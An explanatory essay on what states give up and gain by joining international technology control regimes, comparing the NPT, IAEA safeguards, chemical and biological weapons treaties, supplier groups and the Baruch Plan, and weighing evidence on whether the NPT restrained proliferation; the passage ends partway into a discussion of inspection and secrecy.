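# Sovereignty costs and security benefits of joining international technology control regimes

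## What control regimes ask of a state

A technology control regime is an international arrangement, binding or not, that limits who may make, hold, sell or use a strategically important technology. Governments have built such regimes since the 1940s, mostly to control weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. The best known is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their civilian nuclear programmes. Other treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. Exporting states also meet in informal supplier groups to agree on what they will not sell, and to whom. Researchers and some officials have proposed comparable limits for the most capable AI systems.

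A state that joins a control regime expects to be safer, mainly because other states also restrain themselves, and sometimes because a stronger power offers it a security guarantee. In return, it accepts limits on its own conduct. The burden of these limits is hard to estimate because most of the technologies have both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a government cannot allow or restrict one activity without affecting the other.

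### Options, authority and access

A sovereignty cost is the freedom of action, decision-making authority or secrecy that a state gives up by joining a regime. These losses are worth assessing separately.

A state gives up an option when it promises not to do something it otherwise could, such as building a bomb or selling a rocket engine to a willing customer. The option's value depends on the state's circumstances. Ireland lost little by renouncing nuclear weapons in 1968, but a country bordering a nuclear-armed rival would lose much more. A state gives others authority when an outside body, or the other members together, may decide what a rule means, whether the state has kept it, or what happens if it has not. It gives access when foreigners may read its records, walk through its plants or swab the walls for traces of uranium.

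A regime can require a state to accept vetoes over its exports, inspections, or third-party rulings without requiring all three. In CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, any member could block another member's sale of a listed item, but no one inspected members' factories. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, but neither government let a third party judge disputes between them.

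The losses also differ in how reversible they are. A state can take back authority by leaving the regime, and it can recover a technical option it gave up, though rebuilding the laboratories and teams may take years. It can't recover a secret once a rival has learned it.

The term "sovereignty costs" is fairly recent. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, finds what seems to be its earliest use in a 1994 discussion of the Marshall Plan. In 2000, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal defined it broadly, as a range of costs. At the low end, a state gets a different outcome on some issue from the one it would have chosen. Further along, it loses authority over decisions in a whole field. At the far end, outsiders intrude on the core of statehood, for instance on a government's relations with its own citizens and territory. Brookings' *The Sovereignty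 Wars* (2017) instead divides the American debate of 1919 over joining the League of Nations into questions of authority, autonomy and influence.

Hathaway thinks Abbott and Snidal's definition is too broad because it would attach a sovereignty cost to any rule that changes a state's behaviour. She prefers a definition that she describes as more widely accepted, which counts only reductions in autonomy, meaning outside intervention in a state's domestic authority. She concludes that, under this definition, an agreement that delegates nothing to an international body probably has little or no sovereignty cost. She argues that even delegation has a lower sovereignty cost than its critics suppose, because the state consented to it and can nearly always revoke it. She acknowledges that delegation can be a problem when the people who consent are not the ones who normally make the law, when preferences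 later change, when the international body exceeds its mandate, or when a weak state consented under pressure from a strong one.

The narrower definition may suit trade or human rights law, but for control regimes it would leave out what is often the largest sovereignty cost. A promise never to build nuclear weapons delegates no authority, yet governments found it the hardest promise to make. The argument from consent is sound for authority but weaker for options and access, because a state that leaves a regime recovers neither the years of work it lost nor the secrets it gave up.

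### Why states soften their promises

Abbott and Snidal wanted to explain why states so often negotiate a careful text but stop short of making it fully binding. They begin with the advantages of hard law. According to the summary in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), a hard commitment is more credible because a state that breaks it does more damage to its reputation and sometimes faces sanctions. Hard law also makes monitoring easier and gives the parties a way to settle questions that the text left open. States therefore choose it when the benefits of cooperation are large and cheating would be both tempting and harmful to the others.

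Hard commitments take longer to negotiate, are harder to change, and limit governments in matters they would rather control themselves. When sovereignty costs are high, states soften the commitment until they can accept it. Abbott and Snidal expect these costs to be highest in national security. Softer terms also help when nobody can predict how a technology will develop, or when many governments with different interests must agree on one text.

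For arms control this theory pulls in two directions. Security is where states guard their freedom most closely, and it is also where a partner's cheating can do the most harm, which is the standard reason for wanting hard rules. To see how states have resolved this in practice one needs the scale that Abbott and Snidal worked with, which Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, set out in full. It has three dimensions:

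- Obligation: how far a rule legally binds the state, so that others may judge its conduct by the procedures and arguments of international law.
- Precision: how clearly the rule defines what the state must do, may do or may not do.
- Delegation: how much authority third parties have to apply and interpret the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West declaration on security and human rights, was moderately precise, but its signatories stated that it was not legally binding. Abbott and colleagues score the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The superpowers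 wrote strict, detailed rules and judged compliance themselves, which is roughly what one would expect of states that fear cheating and distrust outside judges.

Negotiators can make a commitment less binding by wording it as a duty to "endeavour" or to "consult", attaching reservations, or adding an escape clause. Most arms control agreements, including the NPT, let a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The effect of a rule's precision depends on delegation. A vague rule leaves the state free to read it as it likes, unless an international body has the authority to interpret it, in which case the vagueness widens that body's powers. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the 1998 conference on an international criminal court, where the United States, wary of broad delegation, pressed for exact definitions of every crime. A government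 subject to an inspectorate has the same reason to want precise rules.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, call the graded definition a minority view and keep "soft law" for promises that fall short of legally binding. They also doubt that any single theory explains why states choose it. One of their own explanations is loss avoidance. When a state breaks a binding rule, retaliation and damage to its reputation hurt it without giving the victim an equal gain, so the parties may prefer soft law, under which a breach causes smaller losses overall. Another is that soft law lets a leading state displace an outdated rule by departing from it, without formal renegotiation. Guzman and Meyer also show that states can follow a commitment that doesn't legally bind them. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, signed in 1979, never came into force because the United States did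 not ratify it, but both superpowers kept to its limits for several years on a reciprocal basis.

Shaffer and Pollack report that some scholars who study how norms work in practice see a text's formal score as a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. They still use the scale to describe the choices open to negotiators before they sign, which seems the right use for it here too. Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude what a rule demands from the scale, and note that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. The scale also doesn't measure access. The 1987 missile treaty let rival inspectors live at the factory gate, yet it would score low on delegation. A state that wants to know how much membership will constrain it has to look at the demands themselves as well as their legal form.

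### The bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is the regime that later proposals most often take as their model, and its terms fit into five articles.

Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any other state make them. Under Article II, every other member promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.

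Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, under which the IAEA uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to verify that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. These safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material it produced itself. All members, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, also agree to supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply.

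Articles IV and VI set out what members get in return. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits each member to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

Granoff (2021), in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, describes the treaty as an exchange in which states without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspection, while the nuclear powers promised "unfettered access" to peaceful technology and negotiations towards eliminating their arsenals. The text promises somewhat less, because the right in Article IV holds only for activities that conform to Articles I and II and does not oblige any particular supplier to sell any particular plant. Some of the states without nuclear weapons saw the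 risk at the time, and Granoff recalls that Germany, Italy and Sweden refused to let the treaty be permanent. The negotiators settled on a first term of 25 years, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

The duties are unequal. Five members keep their weapons and the rest may never have any. The rest must accept safeguards on everything, while the five open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. The difference in legal form is just as large, though people notice it less. Articles II and III are binding and fairly exact, and an international agency checks whether members keep them. Article VI, which the members that gave up the most received in return, is also binding, but Abbott and colleagues cite it as an example of a vague treaty commitment, and no agency supervises it. India has stayed outside the treaty, citing this inequality.

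Lawyers and diplomats still disagree about how much weight each part of the treaty should carry. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner holds that non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament are linked and presumptively equal pillars. An assessment published by the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, finds widespread but not universal agreement with that view. Slow progress on disarmament gives the other members a grievance under the treaty if the pillars are equal, but little more than a disappointment if non-proliferation comes first.

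### From export guidelines to international ownership

Other regimes demand less than the NPT, and some demand more. The order below runs from the lightest demands to the heaviest.

Supplier groups ask their members to restrict exports. Seven Western governments formed the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its members promise to refuse nearly all sales of complete missiles and large drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and to weigh sales of lesser systems and components case by case. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, keeps similar lists for nuclear equipment and dual-use goods. Neither group has a treaty or an inspectorate, and each government issues or refuses its own export licences. A member gives up only some sales and can still build the missiles it refuses to export.

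The guidelines are precise but non-binding, and a strong member can reinterpret them on its own. In July 2020, after the other members had failed to agree on the change, the United States announced that it would treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. Guzman and Meyer describe a similar process, in which a leading state revises a non-binding rule by departing from it. A smaller exporter probably cannot count on the same tolerance from other members.

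The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids more than the NPT but opens members to almost no outside scrutiny. Members may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban is the same for everyone, so it avoids the complaint that the NPT creates two classes of member. But the convention has no inspectorate. Members are meant to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, though many do so irregularly, and a state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. States can also disagree about whether work is peaceful, since the same anthrax culture may serve a vaccine or a weapon and no outside body has the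 authority to decide which.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, keeps accounts of it, reports changes and admits inspectors. The inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has not complied, it reports the matter to the Security Council. But routine inspections mainly cover agreed points in plants that the state itself has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre they had been visiting for years.

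The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol, whose model text its Board approved in 1997. A state that brings one into force takes on two new kinds of duty. It must first tell the agency much more. The declaration covers:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is involved;
- uranium mines and concentration plants;
- every building on a nuclear site, with its use and contents;
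- the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts;
- plans for the fuel cycle over the coming ten years.

The state must also let inspectors into more places. They may ask to see any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for other work. They may visit other declared locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They may also ask to take environmental samples at a location the state never declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means. The state may insist on managed access, shrouding equipment or restricting routes to protect commercial secrets and information useful to bomb-makers. The protocol takes away no further options from the state, so the sovereignty it gives up lies almost entirely in granting access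 and in accepting the greater authority of an agency that now checks whether the declaration is complete as well as correct.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives other states part of that power. Members declare their chemical weapons, destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and open much of their chemical industry to routine inspection. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection of any declared or undeclared site on another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team lands and has no right to refuse the inspection. The organisation's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or beyond the convention's scope. The state may negotiate over the perimeter and manage what the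 team sees, but it must admit the team within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.

On paper, challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention give inspectors the widest access of any large multilateral treaty. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, while IAEA inspectors use their rights under the Additional Protocol every year. A state considering membership should still count challenge inspections as a real exposure, because a rival can decide when to request one.

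The most demanding scheme any government has formally proposed came at the very start, in June 1946, when the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It drew on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen that spring, which argued that inspectors could never reliably police national programmes if every country ran its own uranium plants. An international Atomic Development Authority would therefore own or manage every dangerous step, from the mines to the reactors, and license the harmless ones. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

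The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have limited its sovereignty in three ways. It would have given up the bomb it was developing while the Americans kept theirs through a transition whose stages Washington could hope to control. It would have lost its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. And it would have let a foreign-run body own part of its industry and survey its territory. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite sequence, in which states would first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and work out controls afterwards. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent. Historians still disagree about whether gentler terms could have succeeded, but it seems unlikely,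 because Stalin had already committed great resources to a bomb, which Soviet scientists tested in August 1949.

The table compares the arrangements. Membership figures for the larger treaties are rounded because a few states still join from time to time.

| Arrangement | What a member gives up | Who judges compliance | What outsiders may see | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Most sales of large missiles and drones | Each government | Nothing | 35 |
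| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear sales outside agreed conditions | Each government | Nothing | 48 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Other members; complaints go to the Security Council | Annual reports | Nearly 190 |
| NPT with routine safeguards | Nuclear weapons (except the five) | IAEA, which reports to the Security Council | Declared nuclear material and plants | About 190 in the treaty; just over 180 under comprehensive safeguards |
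| Additional Protocol | No further option | IAEA | The wider fuel cycle, and undeclared places on request | Over 140 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Its own organisation in The Hague | Declared sites, and any other site on a member's demand | 193 |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Nuclear weapons and a national nuclear industry | An international authority, with no veto on punishment | The whole nuclear industry | Never adopted |

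This order is rough. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon but requires members to reveal almost nothing to outsiders, so a state that values secrecy above all might find it easier to accept than routine safeguards, while a state that wanted such weapons would find it hard to accept. Heavy demands do not necessarily keep states away. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most intrusive inspection rights in force and the most members. The supplier groups demand little but have few members, mainly because existing members choose whom to admit.

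### The outside option

Most states should compare membership on the terms offered with their outside option, which is what they can expect if they refuse to join, including any penalties. They should not compare it with the freedom they would have if the regime did not exist, because the regime will be there whether they join or not. Since 1992, for example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material before its members will sell a reactor. A country that rejects those safeguards does not regain the access to reactors that buyers had in the 1960s.

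One can write the test as an inequality. Joining is worthwhile if

S(in) + I − (O + A + X) > S(out) − P.

Here S(in) is the security the state has as a member, and S(out) is the security it has outside while the members keep following the rules. I stands for inducements, the benefits that others offer for joining, such as technology, trade or a guarantee. O, A and X are the costs of lost options, of lost authority and of access, and P is the penalty for refusing. Nobody can measure these terms precisely, and the letters only help to avoid leaving items out. The formula does not include the value of a world without the regime.

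A control regime can make a state worse off and still be worth joining. To use invented numbers, a state might put its position at 10 if the regime had never existed, 7 if it joins and 4 if it refuses. Its complaint is fair, and Hathaway's worry about consent under unequal power applies to it, but staying out would add to its loss. It is just as possible for a state to benefit from a regime and have no reason of its own to join. Such a state might be at 4 without the regime, 7 as a member and 8 outside, because its neighbours' restraint protects it whether or not it signs.

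The two comparisons are the same only for a state whose refusal would prevent the regime or end it. The Soviet Union was in that position in 1946, because no scheme for international ownership of atomic energy could work without it. Its alternative to joining was a world with no control regime and an arms race with the United States.

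## Estimating the security gained from others' restraint

The main security benefit of a control regime comes from other states' restraint. If two neighbours that could build nuclear weapons both agree not to, they avoid an expensive arms race that would have left neither safer. The size of the benefit depends on which rivals join, whether they comply, and what they would have done without the treaty. The last is much harder to find out than the others.

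### When a rival's promise is worth having

Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) describes how states gain security from mutual restraint. Each state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but its neighbours would probably respond by building their own weapons, so it will hold back as long as they do. The NPT lets them coordinate this restraint. *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Lee and Nacht, 2020) adds that the treaty helps these states monitor one another's programmes. The nuclear powers get a different benefit, since each wants to be sure that the others will not give their allies nuclear weapons.

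The security a state gains from joining a treaty depends partly on how likely its rival is to comply. In an invented example, a state scores its security at 9 if it alone has the bomb, 8 if neither it nor its rival does, 4 if both do and 2 if only the rival does. If it builds a bomb and the rival always follows, it ends up at 4. If it joins the treaty, it gets 8 when the rival complies and 2 when the rival cheats. Joining is then the better choice if the chance of the rival complying is above one in three.

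Now suppose that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the state's at all. Building the bomb gives 9 instead of 8 against a rival that abstains, and 4 instead of 2 against one that doesn't, so on these scores the state should always build. In practice a bomb costs money and invites trouble, which may tip the balance the other way. But a state gains from giving up its own weapon only to the extent that its rival's restraint depends on it. (The scores already include the value of the state's own bomb, so anyone who puts them into the inequality for joining should leave out the separate charge for lost options.)

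This dependence can keep several states out at once. Pakistan long said that it would sign the NPT if India did, while India cited both China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, and the treaty's unequal terms. Davis Gibbons and Herzog (2022), in *Durable institution under fire?*, describe the same fear of being tied down while a rival stays free. Their example is the United States, which refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change because China faced no similar limits on its emissions.

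The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, would bind a state only after every other eligible state had ratified it, unless the state waived that condition. Brazil ratified in 1968 without waiving it and accepted the treaty in full only in 1994, the year Argentina joined. Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, argues that states which joined both the NPT and a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone could credibly show their neighbours that they weren't seeking a bomb. For a country whose only plausible nuclear rivals are its neighbours, a regional treaty may provide most of the security benefit.

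A dangerous rival also makes joining more expensive, because, as Lee and Nacht point out, a state without nuclear weapons must pay for larger conventional forces to deter that rival. The states that would gain the most from a rival's restraint therefore tend to lose the most by restraining themselves.

### Sweden and West Germany

Sweden is a good test of how much of this gain a real state could expect. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander of its armed forces publicly called for them, mainly for use against a Soviet invasion. The country had uranium, a reactor programme and an aircraft industry. Its Social Democratic government neither approved a bomb nor ruled one out. From the late 1950s it allowed only research on protection against nuclear attack, but defined such research loosely enough to keep the option open. According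 to Asterisk, a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy in early 1963 named Sweden and Germany among eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973.

Swedish governments tied their restraint to West Germany's. In 1961 Östen Undén, the foreign minister, proposed at the United Nations that states without nuclear weapons should jointly promise not to make or host them. Sweden's participation depended on which other states took part, and West Germany mattered most. A West German bomb would have alarmed Moscow and made a war in central Europe more likely, and it might have led the Soviet Union to tighten its hold on Finland, which lay between Sweden and Soviet territory. The timing of Sweden's accession to the NPT fits this concern. Sweden signed in August 1968 but did not ratify until January 1970, six weeks after West Germany signed. West Germany ratified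 only in 1975, so Sweden accepted a binding duty when West Germany had only signed.

Sweden gained some security from the NPT, but the treaty left in place the largest danger it faced, the arsenal of its main adversary, the Soviet Union. Much of the gain would probably have come even if Sweden had refused to join, because a refusal seems unlikely to have changed West Germany's decision very much. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it relied on American protection. It signed the NPT a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor with a policy of better relations with the East.

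Sweden also had less to give up by then. A bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, the governing party was divided over it, and public opinion had turned against it. Many officers assumed that the United States would help in a war. The weapons work was already running down when Sweden signed, so the treaty mostly made that choice harder for a later government to reverse. An assessor in Stockholm in 1968 could reasonably have recommended joining, but more because Sweden would give up little than because its signature would do much to restrain Germany.

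### Explanations that leave rivals out

Sagan argued that foreign threats explain only some nuclear decisions. In his domestic model, a weapons programme serves people inside the state, such as scientists who want budgets, officers who want a new force, or politicians who want votes. He partly explained India's 1974 test this way, because Indira Gandhi's government was losing support at home when she approved it. Under this model, a treaty can still matter by strengthening the programme's opponents within each government.

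In Sagan's normative model, governments' decisions about nuclear weapons depend on what the weapons symbolize. De Gaulle's France associated them with being a great power. By the 1990s, the NPT had helped make renouncing them a sign of respectability, which Sagan thought was partly why Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil. Lee and Nacht describe this norm spreading rapidly in the early 1990s until almost every state accepted it, and they attribute much of the voluntary compliance to a desire for good standing. They also note that nationalist governments may resent the norm as a foreign imposition.

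In a 1994 article and in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen links nuclear choices to how leaders stay in power. Leaders who depend on growth through trade and foreign investment have little use for a bomb, which frightens investors, invites sanctions and strengthens the military and state industries that oppose an open economy. Leaders who rely on protected industries, the army and nationalist feeling lose less by building one and may gain politically. Solingen argues that this helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan turned away from nuclear weapons despite dangerous neighbours, while Iraq and Libya pursued them.

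Each view leads to different expectations about who joins early, and each has trouble with at least one case.

| Explanation | Joins early | Joins late or never | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival restraint | States without capable rivals, and rivals that join together | States whose rivals stay out or seem likely to cheat | Egypt ratified in 1981 although Israel stayed out |
| Domestic interests | States with no strong nuclear or military lobby | States where powerful groups want a programme | Sweden had such a lobby and still ratified by 1970 |
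| Open economy | Governments that depend on trade and investment | Inward-looking, nationalist governments | Iraq ratified in 1969 |
| Norms | States that value good standing, or whose neighbours have joined | States that see the bomb as a mark of status or the treaty as unfair | Japan, with a strongly anti-nuclear public, ratified only in 1976 |

Egypt is probably the hardest case to explain by rival restraint, since its main rival, Israel, already had the bomb. Solingen's view explains Egypt better, because Anwar Sadat had opened the economy to foreign investment and made peace with Israel. Argentina and Brazil are harder to attribute to either explanation. They gave up their programmes at about the same time and began inspecting each other's nuclear sites in the early 1990s, as one would expect from rival restraint, but both governments were also opening their economies.

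Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when countries sign the treaty in a 2004 working paper, *Leaders and Laggards*. They trace the timing to both security and economic concerns, which gives some support to the rival-restraint explanation and perhaps some to Solingen's. In later work on the decision to seek weapons, they found that a country's level of democracy made no significant difference. So if domestic politics matters, it seems to work through something more specific than that, such as who keeps the leader in office.

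*Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) objects that Sagan treats his models as separate, single causes, and proposes combining them in one account of costs and benefits. The Swedish case supports this, since the German question, the budget and the split in the governing party all favoured the same decision. But which cause was decisive matters a good deal to an assessor. If a neighbour abstains because its leaders want foreign investment, its restraint makes everyone nearby safer, but the treaty may have contributed very little to it. That restraint might also end if a different coalition came to power.

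### Whether membership itself restrains

Lee and Nacht observe that a state with no interest in nuclear weapons does better inside the NPT than outside, because it collects the benefits of membership and gives up nothing it wanted. Ireland, the first to ratify, was one such state. This incentive to join creates a selection problem: members may behave differently from non-members simply because different kinds of state chose to join.

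The resulting error can be very large. In a hypothetical world of a hundred states, eighty would never seek a bomb and twenty each have a 6% chance of seeking one in any year. All eighty uninterested states and ten of the others join a treaty that changes nobody's behaviour. The yearly rate is 6% outside the treaty but about 0.7% inside, because the eighty bring the average down. The treaty therefore appears to make members nine times less likely to seek a bomb.

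*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the records can't easily show whether the treaty restrained its members. Some states joined because they never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to obtain civilian technology, and inspections and the threat of punishment then held them back. In a third group, a later government regretted joining but dared not leave because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, but they had good reason to pretend they had never wanted a bomb.

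McNamara's list of eight states illustrates the difficulty of measuring the NPT's effect. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not build nuclear weapons, and all four had ratified the treaty by 1976. China, India, Israel and South Africa built them, and none was a member at the time. The same pattern would appear whether the treaty worked or the states that had already decided against the bomb were the ones that joined.

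The old forecasts are not a safe baseline either. They overstated demand for nuclear weapons, so a comparison with them overstates what the treaty achieved. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. According to Asterisk, many forecasters assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960, when only three countries had the bomb, that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the means.

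Researchers have used statistics to separate the NPT's effect from the tendency of states that don't want nuclear weapons to join it. The best-known attempt is Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). It models how likely each state was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, using variables that should together reflect how much the state wanted nuclear weapons. It then matches members with non-members that were very similar in the model and compares the two groups. According to CSIS, the estimated chance that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Members were also less likely to acquire them.

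Earlier results were less clear. Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 quantitative studies of the link between the treaty and proliferation. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Part of the disagreement comes from the data. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers must guess when these began and ended. Also, so few states have ever built a bomb that recoding one or two of them can change a result.

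In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Jeffrey Kaplow combines a theory of how institutions spread information with records of government deliberations and several statistical tests, and concludes that the NPT has slowed proliferation. But he also finds that enforcement against violators has been uneven and that the treaty has helped to spread nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without having done so. Using several methods makes his conclusion less dependent on any one list of nuclear programmes, though the cases also rely on incomplete records of secret decisions.

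The most serious doubt is whether any of these studies could succeed. CSIS applies to the NPT the term "fundamentally unidentified", which the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use for questions that available data cannot answer. No one assigned states to the treaty at random, and no one can rerun history without it. Matching corrects only for what researchers can measure, and governments try to conceal a private wish for a bomb. If states with such a wish were slower to join than their measured characteristics predicted, the matched comparison would still overstate the treaty's effect.

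Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that their measure of preferences is imperfect, so they use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to reverse their result. They find that it would have to be quite strong. CSIS regards their study as the most credible statistical answer so far, but leaves open whether the relationship is causal.

That reply makes a zero effect unlikely, but it does little to show how large the effect is. Hidden preferences could bias the estimate in either direction. States that secretly wanted a bomb and stayed out make the treaty look more effective than it is. States such as Iraq and Libya, which pursued weapons as members, make it look less effective, at least where researchers know about their programmes. Members have more reason than others to hide their programmes, so undiscovered ones would again make the treaty look more effective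 than it is. Some of the restraint may also result from American sanctions, an effect that reviewers for ISSF, an online forum on international security, largely accept.

The estimate is also of limited use to a state today because membership often meant less in practice than the treaty text suggests. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* finds that states took nearly ten years on average to bring their required safeguards agreements into force, and that only 55% of members had a comprehensive one in 1995. Many of the rest had little or no nuclear material to inspect. Still, inspections alone can't explain the gap between members and non-members, since members spent many years without them.

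The other problem is that hardly any states remain outside the treaty to compare with members. According to Lee and Nacht, South Sudan is now the only non-member without nuclear weapons. The estimates therefore depend on earlier decades, when there were still comparable countries inside and outside the treaty. They can't show directly how a current member would behave if it left.

For a state worried about its neighbours, case histories may matter more than averages. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty before it tested one. But as many as six members were seeking weapons at once. A rival's membership has so far been good evidence that it does not have a bomb, but weaker evidence that it is not trying to get one.

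### What to count as a benefit

Even a treaty that changed no state's intentions could have some value by helping to reveal them. In *Selective Enforcement*, Kaplow shows how this might work with several agreements of increasing strictness. An observer learns little if every state joins the mildest, but can tell roughly how much control each state is willing to accept from which stricter agreements it also joins. A government that sees a rival accept an Additional Protocol as well as routine safeguards can worry less about the worst case, and perhaps spend less on preparing for it. But Kaplow also finds that states with a strong record of joining are less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear plants if they do seek weapons, so a state that cheats despite a good reputation may meet a weaker response.

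To estimate the main benefit, an assessor can start by listing the states that could build the weapon and whose possession of it would do real harm. The assessor then estimates the probability that each of these states seeks the weapon if there is no treaty, if there is a treaty that the assessor's own state does not join, and if there is a treaty that the assessor's state joins. Only the difference between the second and third probabilities is a benefit of joining, because the assessor's state would get the rest of the reduction without joining.

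Taken at face value, Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures imply that when a rival joins the treaty, its chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year falls by about 5.5 percentage points. An assessor who suspects that selection accounts for half of that would use 2.75. If the rival will join only when the assessor's state does, the assessor can attribute all 2.75 points to the state's own signature. If that signature raises the chance that the rival joins by just 20 percentage points, the assessor can attribute only 0.55 points to it. The halving and the 20 points are guesses, and pursuing a bomb is a long way from having one, but this rough calculation shows that influence over a rival can matter as much as the treaty's effectiveness. Sweden in 1968 would have had to assume that it had little influence on West Germany, while Argentina and Brazil could each have assumed that they had a lot of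 influence on the other.

A neighbour may never have wanted the weapon, or may abstain because an ally protects it. It would probably have abstained whether or not the state making the assessment signed, so its restraint should not count as a benefit of signing.

The estimate also needs a time limit. A rival that keeps its promise may still build enrichment plants and train the people it would need to make a weapon. About two dozen countries retain some nuclear latency as a hedge, according to Asterisk. Against such a rival, the treaty provides a period of warning, whose length depends on how close the rival already is to a weapon and how soon anyone would notice a change. If the rival's restraint rests on a particular government's economic plans, the assessor should redo the estimate when that government falls.

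## Weighing inspection against the exposure of secrets

The more a state can see of a rival's programme, the more warning it gets of cheating, but the rival will want to see as much in return. Inspectors who come to count missiles may also learn how the base is guarded and how short it is of fuel. Monitoring intrusive enough to prove compliance may therefore reveal secrets a rival can use, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

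The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. If two rivals both cut back, they could keep the same military balance and share the savings. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect its military. With enough access, neither side would have to trust the other, so they ask why states refuse to grant it.

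### How much monitoring a deal needs

The model has two states, one that might arm and one that might inspect it. In each period, the inspecting state either offers terms for settling their disputes or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The state that might arm decides whether to admit inspectors, accept the terms, and spend money on arming in secret. Under a deal, it receives better terms in return for not arming, and it loses them if the inspecting state catches it arming.

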